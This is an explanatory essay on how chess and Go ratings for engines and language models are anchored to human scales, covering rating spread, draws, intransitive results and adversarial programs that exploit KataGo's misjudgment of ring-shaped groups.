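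Suppose a language model plays 30 games against Stockfish set to 1500 and scores 18 points. A score of 60 percent means a lead of 70 rating points, so the tester reports a rating of 1570. If the calibration is good, the model should score about the same against an engine rated about 1500 on CCRL's list. To call 1570 a human level, the tester must also assume, without support from the calibration, that such an engine would break even with people rated 1500 on whichever human scale the reader has in mind.

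If the assumption is wrong and every opponent's rating is too high by some amount, the 1570 is too high by the same amount, because it is a performance rating and expected scores depend only on rating differences. Suppose Stockfish at 1500 really plays like a person rated 1300. The language model's rating should then have been 1370, and a second model that scored 76 percent against the same setting should have had 1500 instead of 1700. The second model is still 130 points ahead, and the ranking is correct.

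Playing more games does not correct a wrong anchor. It only makes the ratings more precise around the same error. The margin of error does not reveal the problem either, because it depends on the number of games and the expected scores, which are the same whether the anchor is right or wrong. SSDF's margins had this limitation too. In the 1995 text, the program Genius 3.0 has a rating of 2440, with a 95 percent interval from 2391 to 2494. The cut SSDF made to its ratings in the year 2000 was about twice the margin on either side.

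Stockfish's developers say in their FAQ that rating the full-strength program on a human scale like FIDE's is "an almost impossible task", because a human would so rarely win or draw against it.

### Chess ratings of language models

Two public projects that rate language models at chess have avoided engine lists and anchored their scales to sites where people play.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, used the engine Dragon, which has 25 skill levels. Following an estimate the engine's makers based on chess.com games, they rated level 1 at 250 and added 125 points for each further level. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, played 30 games against each of levels 1 to 5 and level 10, and was rated 758. Kolasani and colleagues concluded that this was only slightly above the average player and far below a human master.

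Both comparisons depend on the anchor, whose perfectly even steps of 125 points look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. If the levels are really 150 points weaker than stated, o3's rating drops to about 608 and may no longer be above average. But o3 would still be far below master level even if the anchor were wrong by several hundred points.

The LLM Chess website has since added a step to the rating process. It first rates a random mover by its games against Dragon, then uses the random mover as an opponent for many of the models. Any error in the ratings assigned to Dragon's levels therefore also affects the ratings of models that have never played Dragon. The site warns readers not to compare its chess.com-based numbers with FIDE ratings.

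The other project, chessbenchllm, uses Lichess's Classical ratings, which cover slower games. Its language models play each other and a set of anchor programs with fixed ratings. Apart from the random mover, these are Eubos, a conventional engine rated 2357, and two versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players. The anchors have played thousands of games on Lichess, so their ratings are much better linked to human ratings than SSDF's ever were.

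The Maia programs also show why a measured rating is better than a nominal one. The numbers in the names maia-1100 and maia-1900 are the ratings of the people whose games the programs were trained on, but their own Lichess ratings are 1628 and 1816. A tester who used the names as ratings would rate the weaker program 528 points too low and the stronger one 84 points too high, and would expect a gap of 800 points instead of 188.

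The highest-rated language model in chessbenchllm's November 2026 standings, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting, with 2243. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 1867, both on high settings. Chessbenchllm uses survey data from the site ChessGoals to convert Lichess ratings between 1715 and 2500 into estimated FIDE ratings, and gets about 2132 for Gemini.

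An estimate of 2132 would make Gemini a strong club player, but that number is much less certain than it looks. Gemini's rating comes from 13 games, and its 95 percent interval runs from 2038 to 2449 on the Lichess scale. The site's conversions for other players near those values put the lower end at about 1825 FIDE points and the upper end above 2265. This range accounts only for chance in the game results. It leaves out errors in the survey and any difference between how the models play against programs and how they would play against people. The leaderboard's author expects them to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

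Three ratings for o3 look like human ratings but differ by up to 928 points. Kolasani and colleagues gave it 758, chessbenchllm gave it 1334, and Chessdom (2025) reported an "estimated human rating" of 1686 for it in Kaggle's Game Arena, a competition between language models. The ratings have different anchors and were produced under different playing conditions. Kolasani and colleagues used the low reasoning setting, withheld the earlier moves of the game, and made the model request the board and the legal moves through separate commands. When they gave a related model, o4-mini, this information directly, its score against a random mover rose from 73 to 97 percent. The published figures don't show how much of the 928-point gap comes from the anchors and how much from the way the model was made to play.

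When a list has several anchors, errors in their values can also change the ranking. An error that all the anchors share moves every player equally, but chessbenchllm's anchors got their values in different ways, so their errors may differ. If a random mover really belongs at 200 on the Lichess scale, models that earned their points mainly against it are rated up to 200 points too high, while models that played mainly against the Maias are hardly affected. A weak model could then rank above a slightly better one because they faced different opponents.

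## Why equal rating gaps mean different things in different pools

An anchor fixes a list at a single rating. The list's spread, the number of rating points it assigns to a given difference in skill, determines how far the other players' ratings are from the anchor. Two lists with different spreads can agree at one rating and differ by hundreds of points elsewhere, as CCRL and CEGT do in Kaufman's example.

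Commenters in Kaufman's thread checked the lower part of both lists against results with people. In 2001 the program Rebel Century and Loek van Wely, then tenth in the world with a rating of 2714, each won two games of a four-game match. The program is rated 2543 on CCRL and 2379 on CEGT. With two wins each, the match has a standard error of about 174 points, so the result fits CCRL's rating easily and CEGT's only just. Another commenter, Vincent Lejeune, pointed to Deep Fritz 10, which beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. It is rated 2830 on CCRL and 2659 on CEGT, and Lejeune guessed that its true FIDE level was close to 3000.

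If they are right, old programs' ratings on engine lists are too low, whereas the complaint about SSDF in 2000 was that the best programs' ratings were too high. A list whose ratings are too spread out will have both errors.

### Tomic's argument

Tomic, who saw both faults in the SSDF list in May 2000, also offered an explanation. Programs of the time had much the same strengths (short-range tactics, prepared openings and endgame tables) and the same weaknesses (strategy and long-range planning), while people differ from each other in more ways. A program that calculates a little further than a near copy of itself can win wherever the copy miscalculates, and the copy can't exploit any other weakness in return. The same improvement matters in only some games against people.

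Tomic illustrated this by treating each aspect of play as a dimension in space and each improvement as a step of length 1. In one dimension, two improvements put a program 2 units ahead. In two dimensions, the steps may be at right angles, which gives a distance of √2. Tomic averaged over the possible combinations, counting each as equally likely, and got (2 + √2 + 2)/3 = 1.80 for two dimensions and 1.71 for three. If the dimension of each step is chosen at random, the averages are 1.71 and 1.61. The illustration shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because the shrinkage also depends on the number of steps. A hundred steps, each in a new dimension, would cover 10 units instead of 100.

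So the size has to come from data. Tomic proposed recomputing the SSDF list from the same games with a smaller number in place of Elo's 400. The rating gap for an expected score p is then

D = F × log10(p/(1 − p))

with F somewhere between 200 and 300. He would have chosen F by least squares, using known results of both strong and weak programs against people. With F = 240, odds of 10 to 1 between two programs would mean a gap of 240 points, and every gap on the list would shrink to 60 percent of its old size.

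A list rescaled in this way may predict results against people well, but the ordinary human formula will then underestimate the stronger program's score in games between programs. For a 240-point lead, the formula gives an expected score of 80 percent, but the stronger program would still score 91 percent against the weaker. Predicting those games requires a formula with F = 240.

Some evidence supports Tomic's view that a rating gap between engines corresponds to a smaller gap on the human scale. Sonas's 2003 comparison of the top SSDF ratings with results against people works out to 62 human points for 200 engine points, or 0.31 human points per engine point. That is below Tomic's range of 0.5 to 0.75, although Sonas had few results against people.

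In 2021 Kaufman took a different approach, trying to estimate the ratings that engines would plausibly earn against people. He used the neural-network engine Lc0 as a stand-in for a strong human, slowing it to about ten positions per second so that it sometimes blundered. Each engine played a 200-game match against it. The rating gaps between ordinary engines were much smaller than when they play each other, and the reduction roughly matched earlier estimates for human opponents. This is what one would expect if Tomic was right about similar programs. Kaufman set the slowed Lc0 at 3100 because that agreed with the few human results available, and got 3594 for Stockfish 13 in blitz and 3412 in rapid chess.

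No people took part, and Uri Blass doubted that Lc0 plays much like a person. He thought it was better than people in the opening and worse in the endgame. The shrinkage was also uneven. Stockfish 13 with its strength setting at 2000, 2500 and 2850 got blitz ratings of 2536, 3046 and 3239. The 500-point gap between the lower two settings stayed about the same, while the 350-point gap between the upper two shrank to 193.

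### One engine on several lists

Similarity between programs isn't the only thing that changes a list's spread. Stockfish 17.1 has at least five ratings, which come from De Billoëz, CCRL, Banks, Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025):

| List | Games | Stockfish 17.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL 40/15 | Ordinary chess, 40 moves in 15 minutes | about 3600 |
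| CCRL Blitz | Ordinary chess, 2 minutes plus 1 second per move | 3792 |
| CCRL DFRC | Each side's pieces shuffled separately | 3797 |
| Pohl's list | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, unbalanced openings | 3857 |
| CCRL Chess960 | Both sides' pieces shuffled the same way, 40 moves in 2 minutes | 4081 |

Part of this range comes from the anchors. Pohl, an engine tester in Berlin, fixes Stockfish 19's rating at 3905. He calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess has had no realistic Elo numbers since engines became superhuman.

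The anchors don't fully explain the differences between lists. In April 2023, the blog post *Breaking the 4000 Barrier* noted that Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4000 on CCRL's Chess960 list, more than 250 points higher than any engine on three other CCRL lists. The blogger could not find out why.

Six single-processor engines appear in the same version on both CCRL's May 2026 blitz list and the top 55 of its September Chess960 list. The three strongest lead the other three by an average of 196 points in blitz and 279 in Chess960. Chess960 ratings are about 180 points higher than blitz ratings for the weaker three and about 270 higher for the stronger three. The difference for individual engines ranges from 128 points for pawn 4.0 to 335 for Reckless 0.9.0, so a single scaling factor describes the pattern only roughly. The two lists use similar time limits, so the starting positions are the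 most likely cause of the wider gaps in Chess960.

### Draws, time limits and openings

Draws are probably the main reason why the same engines stand closer together on one list than on another. As on Kominek's ladders, an engine that draws a share d of its games can't score more than 1 − d/2. On CCRL's 40/15 list, Stockfish 17 drew 83.9 percent of its games and scored 57.6 percent, according to figures posted in reply to chesskobra in *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?* It therefore won about 15.7 percent and lost less than half a percent. With that many draws, even an engine that never lost could not show a lead of more than 56 rating points over its opponents. On the blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 lost about as rarely but won a quarter of its games. It drew 74.8 percent, which raises the limit to 89 points.

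Longer time limits lead to fewer mistakes and more draws, which brings ratings closer together. In De Billoëz's thread, Kominek gave this as the reason Stockfish 17.1's ratings in blitz and in slower games differ by 200 points.

The starting position also affects the rating gap. Kominek compared the ten strongest engines in his data with twelve others rated about 160 points lower, separately for each of his 324 starting positions. The average gap between the two groups ranged from 84 to 245 points. Draws made up 52 percent of games from the position with the widest gap and 81 percent from the one with the narrowest. The standard chess starting position gave the third-narrowest gap. A tester could nearly triple the gap between the same engines by choosing different openings. Pohl uses unbalanced openings, which give White an advantage from the start, to widen rating gaps. In his current test,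 White won 36.4 percent of the games, Black won 0.1 percent, and only 63.4 percent were drawn, even with half an hour per side.

How testers count draws makes an even larger difference. The Stockfish project reported that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colors reversed. Ignoring the tied pairs and putting odds of 4 to 1 into the Elo formula gives a lead of 241 points. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* the programmer Ed Schröder left out all drawn games and got a rating of 4098 for Stockfish 13.

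Peter Berger, another contributor to De Billoëz's thread, sometimes plays the latest Stockfish or Lc0 against the old engine Crafty at slow time limits, and says Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games. One draw in ten means a gap of 512 points. On CCRL's blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 is 819 points ahead of Crafty 25.3, which would mean one draw in about 56 games. Berger was reporting from memory, and his conditions differed from CCRL's, but the gap looks much smaller in his direct games than on the list.

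Draws, time limits and openings explain well why engine lists differ from each other. But Tomic's explanation for SSDF, that the programs are similar, still seems the best one for why engines that are far apart on a list differ by less against people. SSDF's machines played at tournament speed, so fast games can't have stretched its list, and more draws would have narrowed the gaps.

### The rating program

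Two testers could also get different spreads from exactly the same games by using different rating programs. Kaufman attributes the difference between CCRL and CEGT to the programs Bayeselo and Ordo. An engine rated 2400 on CCRL would have perhaps 2175 on CEGT. The lists agree at 3500, so the engine is 1,100 points below that level on CCRL and 1,325 below it on CEGT, which makes the gap 17 percent smaller on CCRL. That is about the size of difference the programs would produce. Laskos, in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, cites a comparison by the tester Adam Hair, who found that Bayeselo's default settings compressed ratings by 10 to 30 percent over ranges of 800 points or more. In the thread where Muller gave his rule of thumb about 400-point gaps, someone tested Bayeselo with three engines. It rated the best 331 or 345 points above the worst, depending on the settings, which the tester considered 50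 or 37 points too few.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, Kaufman compared the programs on his own test games. Bayeselo's gaps were about 10 percent larger than Ordo's when two versions of his engine Komodo played a set of other engines, and often about 50 percent larger when the two versions played each other. One correction factor therefore won't suit every Bayeselo list. A CCRL tester in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* prefers to say that Ordo expands ratings, and considers both programs statistically sound. The tester also recalls that CCRL once lowered its whole list by 100 points because the group felt the ratings were too high. Like SSDF's corrections, this changed the level of the ratings but not the gaps between them.

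### Compression and dilation

Kominek objects to calling high engine ratings "inflated", as people often do. He argues that inflation makes sense for human lists, because newcomers bring points into the pool or take them out, but that an engine list has no stock of points that could grow. He prefers "compression" and "dilation", which describe a change in spread without implying that somebody made a mistake.

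Whether a list is called inflated or dilated matters because someone who believes it is inflated will subtract a constant from every rating. If the list is dilated, that corrects the ratings at the top but makes those at the bottom less accurate.

Dilation can also vary within a list. According to Kominek, older versions of Stockfish stretch the scale and neural-network versions compress it, so a list that mixes them is a compromise between the two. Tomic had anticipated something like this when he wrote that a drastically new kind of program would need its own factor.

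### The human scale was stretched too

Even in games between humans, rating gaps overstated how well the higher-rated player would score. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on the changes he had proposed to FIDE as a consultant, Sonas (2024) compared five years of rated games with FIDE's table of expected scores. Players with a 200-point lead should have scored 76 percent but scored 68, which corresponds to a lead of only 131 points under the Elo formula. Those with a 500-point lead scored about 85 percent in standard chess, 83 in rapid and 82 in blitz. Even the 85 percent score corresponds to a lead of only about 300 points.

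Sonas also compared how players of different ratings did against the same opposition. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated about 1000 scored 19 percent instead of the expected 8, which is a performance rating of 1144. Players rated about 2000 had a performance rating of 1731 against the same opponents. The published gap of 1,000 points was therefore a gap of 587 points in performance. The gap was almost the same against opponents rated near 1800. Results between masters were closer to the expected scores, though the favorites also scored less than expected.

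Sonas concluded that the ratings were "too spread out", and he traced this mainly to the way FIDE rated newcomers. From 2015 on, far more new players entered near the bottom of the list than near the top, and many of them were better than their first ratings. They took points from established players, who then became underrated and took points from others. Every January from 2010 on, the list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players at 2200 or above, although the total number of players grew enormously. Sonas thought it implausible that almost none of the newcomers had reached master strength.

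FIDE responded in March 2024 by compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) also lists a new rating floor of 1400, a new calculation of first ratings, and the removal of the once-per-event limit on using the 400-point rule. In Sonas's simulations, the compression would have removed about two thirds of the discrepancy between expected and actual scores.

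*FIDE rating changes* (2024), an independent analysis of the October 2024 list, found that the drift of ratings had become mild but had not stopped. The 28,529 players who had joined since March averaged 1571. The average newcomer of 2023 would have had 1599 after the compression, so new players were entering slightly closer to the floor. The analyst warned against reading much into seven months of data.

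FIDE's change affects any conversion from an engine list to human ratings. Suppose one engine point was worth 0.6 human points for weak engines before March 2024. FIDE then multiplied every gap between human ratings below 2000 by 0.6, so the same engine point is now worth 0.36 human points below 2000 and still 0.6 above it.

Finding such a factor requires games between rated people and engines of different strengths. Results between engines, or between people, don't show how much a stronger engine gains against people. In Sonas's data, a score of 68 percent went with a gap of 200 points on FIDE's old list, while the Elo formula gives a gap of 131. Matching gaps by the scores inside each pool would therefore make an engine point worth about 1.5 human points, the opposite of what Tomic argued.

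### Converting a rating outside the range of the data

The simplest conversion that allows for spread is a straight line. If both lists agree at 2500 and one engine point is worth c human points, an engine with the rating M has the human rating

H = 2500 + c × (M − 2500)

If the two scales agree at 2500 and c = 0.6, an engine rated 3600 is 1,100 engine points above 2500. Those points are worth 660 human points, so H = 3160. Subtracting the offset measured at 2500 would miss this 440-point difference, because the offset there is zero.

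Tomic's range for F, 200 to 300, corresponds to values of c from 0.5 to 0.75:

| Engine rating | c = 0.5 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.75 | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 2400 | 2380 | 2350 | 50 |
| 2700 | 2600 | 2620 | 2650 | 50 |
| 3000 | 2750 | 2800 | 2875 | 125 |
| 3600 | 3050 | 3160 | 3325 | 275 |
| 4093 | 3297 | 3456 | 3695 | 398 |

The effect of an error in the factor c grows in proportion to the distance from 2500. Near 2500, almost any value of c gives a sensible answer, so a tester who only checks engines there will not notice a bad one.

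All three factors place the engine rated 3600 above Carlsen, who is rated 2804. The two would be equal if c were about 0.28. The ratio of 0.31 from SSDF's last human results would put the engine at 2841, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Stockfish's developers that a person would very rarely win or draw. So a ratio from a few years of games can be badly wrong when applied to a much longer range.

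How precisely can games against people determine c? Suppose one group of engines averages 2300 on the engine list and another 2700, and each group plays enough games against people to fix its human rating with a standard error of 40 points. That takes about 75 games per group against equal opponents, with no draws. The standard error of c is

SE(c) = sqrt(40² + 40²) / 400 = 0.14

At 2500, in the middle of the data, the converted rating has a standard error of only 28 points. At 3600 it is

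sqrt(28² + (1100 × 0.14)²) ≈ 158

so with c = 0.6 the 95 percent interval for the engine runs from about 2850 to 3470. Four times as many games would cut the error to 79 points. Choosing groups at 2100 and 2900 instead, with the original number of games, would do almost as well, at 83 points. A wide range of engine strengths is therefore nearly as valuable as a large number of games.

These intervals still assume that the line stays straight beyond the last engine that has played people. FIDE's compression put a bend in the human scale at 2000, and Kaufman's list shrank the upper part of Stockfish's strength settings much more than the lower part. Suppose people have played engines rated up to 3000, and c is 0.6 up to that point. If c stays at 0.6 above 3000, an engine at 3600 has a human rating of 3160. If c falls to 0.3, the rating is 2980, and if it rises to 0.9, the rating is 3340. All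 three conversions fit the games below 3000 equally well.

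## When strength depends on the opponent

Converting ratings with either a constant or a straight line gives each engine a single human rating, which assumes that the engine is equally strong against everybody. This assumption can fail mildly, when it is clear who is better than whom but the gaps between players don't add up. The failure is worse if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no set of single ratings can match all three results.

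### Gaps that don't add up

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good derived the model in 1955 from the rule that player A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. In rating points, this means that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, a rule called additivity.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of three players who break the rule. A scores 55 percent against B, B scores 52 percent against C, and A scores 90 percent against C. The order is clear, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. By the Elo formula, A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 14. Together these give A a 49-point lead over C, which predicts a score of 57 percent. A's actual score of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of 382 points.

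A's lead over C on a rating list depends on who plays whom. If A and C never meet, the list shows a lead of 49 points. If all three pairs play equally often, the best fit puts A 221 points above C. This fit underestimates A's advantage in the games against C and overestimates the gaps in the other two pairings. For example, it predicts 67 percent for A against B.

Now suppose that the pool contains several copies of B, such as versions of one program that all get the same results. Every copy adds games against A and against C, so the games between A and C count for less and less. With the same number of games between every two players, the fitted ratings come out as follows:

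| Copies of B in the pool | A's fitted lead over C | Predicted score for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 78 percent |
| 3 | 145 | 70 percent |
| 10 | 88 | 62 percent |
| 100 | 53 | 58 percent |

A's true score against C is 90 percent in every row, and more games would not bring the prediction any closer. (Lanctot and colleagues report a prediction of 63 percent for ten copies.)

Engine lists usually include several versions of the same engine, and successive versions are nearly identical. If a person played a few games against the top engine on such a list, those games would have little weight compared with the many that connect the two through similar programs.

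Failures of additivity can also put players in the wrong order, even without copies. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of such cases. In one, player 1 scores 55 percent against each of the other two players, so it ought to come first, while player 2 scores 95 percent against player 3. If all pairs play equally often, player 1 averages 1.10 points from one game against each opponent and player 2 averages 1.40, so the fit puts player 2 ahead by 77 rating points. An engine can therefore outrank one that beats it head to head if it scores much better against weak engines.

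Some researchers have designed ratings that don't change when somebody adds copies. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended this property from two-player contests to games with many players and partly shared interests. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar method on language models. Adding redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model lowered its place in the Elo ranking but didn't change its place in the new one. These methods are designed to rank a single pool fairly, but their ratings don't convert into points on a human scale.

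### From uneven gaps to cycles

Hamilton and colleagues use a result that connects the two failures. Any table of leads between pairs of players splits in exactly one way into a set of ratings and a remainder that runs in a circle. For the three players of Lanctot and colleagues, the ratings put A 146 points above B and B 125 points above C. The remainder is 111 points per pair and favors B over A, C over B, and A over C. It reduces A's lead over B to 35 and B's lead over C to 14, and raises A's lead over C from 271 to 382. If the remainder were more than 146 points, the players would form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

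In rock-paper-scissors, ratings explain none of the results. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and so predicts 50 percent for every pairing, although the result of every pairing is certain.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, cycles can happen by luck, so a few of them in the results are not evidence against it. But the model implies that a cycle is equally likely in either direction. If A, B and C each play one game against each other, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is the same as the chance that all three games go the other way. If one direction keeps occurring more often than the other, the model is wrong for these players.

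### A chess model with two ratings

Ordinary chess engines explore many continuations before they move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a neural network to play without this search. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, about 15 billion evaluations in all, and trained the network to predict them. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

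The largest version of the network had a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess when it played only people and 2299 when it played only bots. If these ratings belonged to two different players, the Elo formula would give the higher-rated one an expected score of 97 percent against the other.

The choice between the two numbers also affected other programs' ratings. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among engines and anchored the scores to the network's rating against bots, which put Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move at 2935. Anchoring to the network's rating against people would have put Stockfish at 3531.

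The team considered three explanations for the discrepancy. The first is that people tend to resign lost games and bots don't. This matters because the network had trouble finishing games. Its input was only the current position, and in a winning position several moves could look like certain wins, so it might switch between plans until it let the opponent escape. The second is that people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may be miscalibrated. The third came from a chess master, who found occasional tactical mistakes in the network's games. Bots may punish such mistakes more severely than people do.

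Miscalibration would be an ordinary offset that should affect all programs about equally. The other two explanations would mean that this network really does better against people than its results against programs suggest. The team had already partly weakened the first explanation by letting Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when all five seemed more than 99 percent certain to win and Stockfish agreed.

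Critics also questioned who the human opponents were. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically. People have to look for the bot and challenge it, and those who do may differ from other players with the same rating. One critic doubted that a rating earned this way showed grandmaster strength. The researchers answered that the network had played people of all levels, lost only 2 of 365 games, and beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. They added that many of the accounts rated around 1500 belonged to much stronger players, and the critic accepted the reply.

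The 365 games are weaker evidence than they look. If none of them were drawn, 363 wins and 2 losses put the network about 900 points above its average opponent, but two more losses would have reduced that to about 780. The match against the grandmaster is more informative. By itself, a 6–0 result supports only a lead of at least about 75 points, with 95 percent confidence. But a player whose true strength was 2299 would have at most a 15 percent chance of winning a game against someone rated 2600, a fairly low rating for a grandmaster in Lichess blitz. The chance of winning six in a row would be less than 1 in 80,000. Even if the team picked its best result, 2299 was clearly too low for the network's strength against people.

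It is unclear how much of the 596 points comes from an offset between the two groups and how much from the way this network plays. Finding out would require several different programs to play both people and bots. If all of them were rated about 600 points higher against people than against bots, the offset would explain nearly all of the difference. Ruoss and colleagues measured several programs against bots but only their own largest network against people, because those games took so much time. They considered the discrepancy interesting but not central to their work, and wrote that the claim of grandmaster-level play held only against human opponents.

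The answer would matter for other bots on Lichess, because a bot's rating there can be based on very few games against people. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a blitz rating of 1493 for a small chess model and concludes that the model is better than 51 percent of the players on Lichess. Only about seven of the model's 55 blitz games (13 percent) were against people. If bots on Lichess are generally several hundred points stronger than people with the same rating, the model is far better than the average player.

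Chess puzzles don't depend on whether the opponent is human or machine, but they measure something narrower than playing strength. DeepMind's network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles and AlphaZero, using search, solved 95.6 percent, yet AlphaZero was rated 171 points higher in the team's tournament. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one training method raised a model's puzzle accuracy from 93.85 to 96.80 percent but lowered its playing strength by 258 points.

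### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In the chess case, the network's rating depended on the group it played, but nobody showed a cycle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for one in Go by training a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead kept KataGo fixed and trained the adversary on its own moves in games between the two. The adversary could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but otherwise it played by the normal rules. It first played early versions of KataGo that used little search, then stronger ones as it improved. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

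The finished adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. The team estimated that KataGo was much stronger than the best humans at this setting. Even with 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72 percent of its games against the adversary.

The adversary won by exploiting KataGo's errors in evaluating large groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo evaluated these ring-shaped groups as safe until it was too late to save them. People find the same positions easy to judge.

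Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, then played the adversary twice and won both games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The large margins make the result more convincing than two games would normally be. The page mentions one weakness of the test, since the adversary chose its moves as if its opponent were a weak version of KataGo. The team expected the adversary to lose even with an accurate model of Wang.

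Wang beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat Wang, which completes the cycle. A score of 97 percent means a lead of 604 rating points, so a list based only on the games between the adversary and KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which was itself above every human. Adding Wang's two wins would put Wang, a novice, at the top.

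The adversary's rating would still be misleading if it played a wider range of opponents. Suppose KataGo is rated 2,500 points above a group of amateurs, and the adversary plays equally many games against each, scoring 97 percent against KataGo and 3 percent against the amateurs. The best-fitting rating for the adversary is then 1,250 points below KataGo and 1,250 above the amateurs. At that rating, the Elo formula predicts that the adversary will lose almost every game to KataGo and win almost every game against the amateurs, which is the opposite of what happens.

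The distortion is large even where the adversary seldom wins. Without any further training, it won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. A 3.5 percent score corresponds to a rating 576 points below the opponent's. The top human on Goratings was then rated 3828. If ELF OpenGo had been only as strong as that player, the adversary's score would imply a rating of about 3250, enough to rank among the world's top 250 professionals.

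People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, a performance 458 points above the bot's rating. These wins should count even though a computer found the trick, because chess professionals also prepare with computers, and their results count toward their ratings no matter where their ideas came from.

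Ordinary games between programs would not have revealed such weaknesses. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo playing without search in 99.9 percent of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from losing in this way. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one, so a rating list would have put it about 30 points lower, even though the unprotected version lost nearly every game to the adversary.

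### Retraining the Go programs

KataGo's rating might be valid against everyone if developers could remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) examined three defenses and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already added positions with ring-shaped groups to the program's training games. Tseng and colleagues tested two versions trained on these positions. For the second defense, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

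| Defense | Visits per move | Win rate of the new adversary | Implied rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91 percent | 402 |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 percent | 42 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 percent | −56 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 percent | 252 |
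| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 percent | 220 |

Retraining worked well against adversaries that the program had already faced. With the added positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. New adversaries then used variations that look almost the same to a person, which the program again misjudged. Most of them still used ring-shaped groups, but the one that won 91 percent of its games used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason. Training these adversaries often took little computing power. The one that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the program it beat.

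The defenses did make attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. The adversary that won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits won only 4 percent when it used 4,096. In rating terms, this eightfold increase in search moved the adversary from 252 points ahead of the program to 552 behind. A single rating for this adversary would depend heavily on the search setting the tester chose.

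The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because the copies misjudge them too and don't steer toward them. If so, strong results against similar programs are poor evidence of how well a program will do against opponents who play differently.

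### How often real games break the rules

These adversaries had to be trained on purpose, and such cycles may be rare in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. The available measurements partly support the idea that cycles are rare in ordinary play.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in records of more than one billion human games from Lichess and another chess server. They sorted the players into narrow rating groups, worked out which group did better against which, and counted the sets of three groups that formed a cycle. Cycles were most common between about 1300 and 1700 and became rarer above and below that range.

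Each group contains many people with different styles, so averaging their results can hide cycles between individuals. Where two groups had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the score that Elo predicts. These predicted scores can't form a cycle among themselves, and missing games are most likely at very high and very low ratings, so the predicted scores may account for part of the decline there.

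Bertrand and colleagues examined individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive. Results for the computer game StarCraft II were less transitive, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times.

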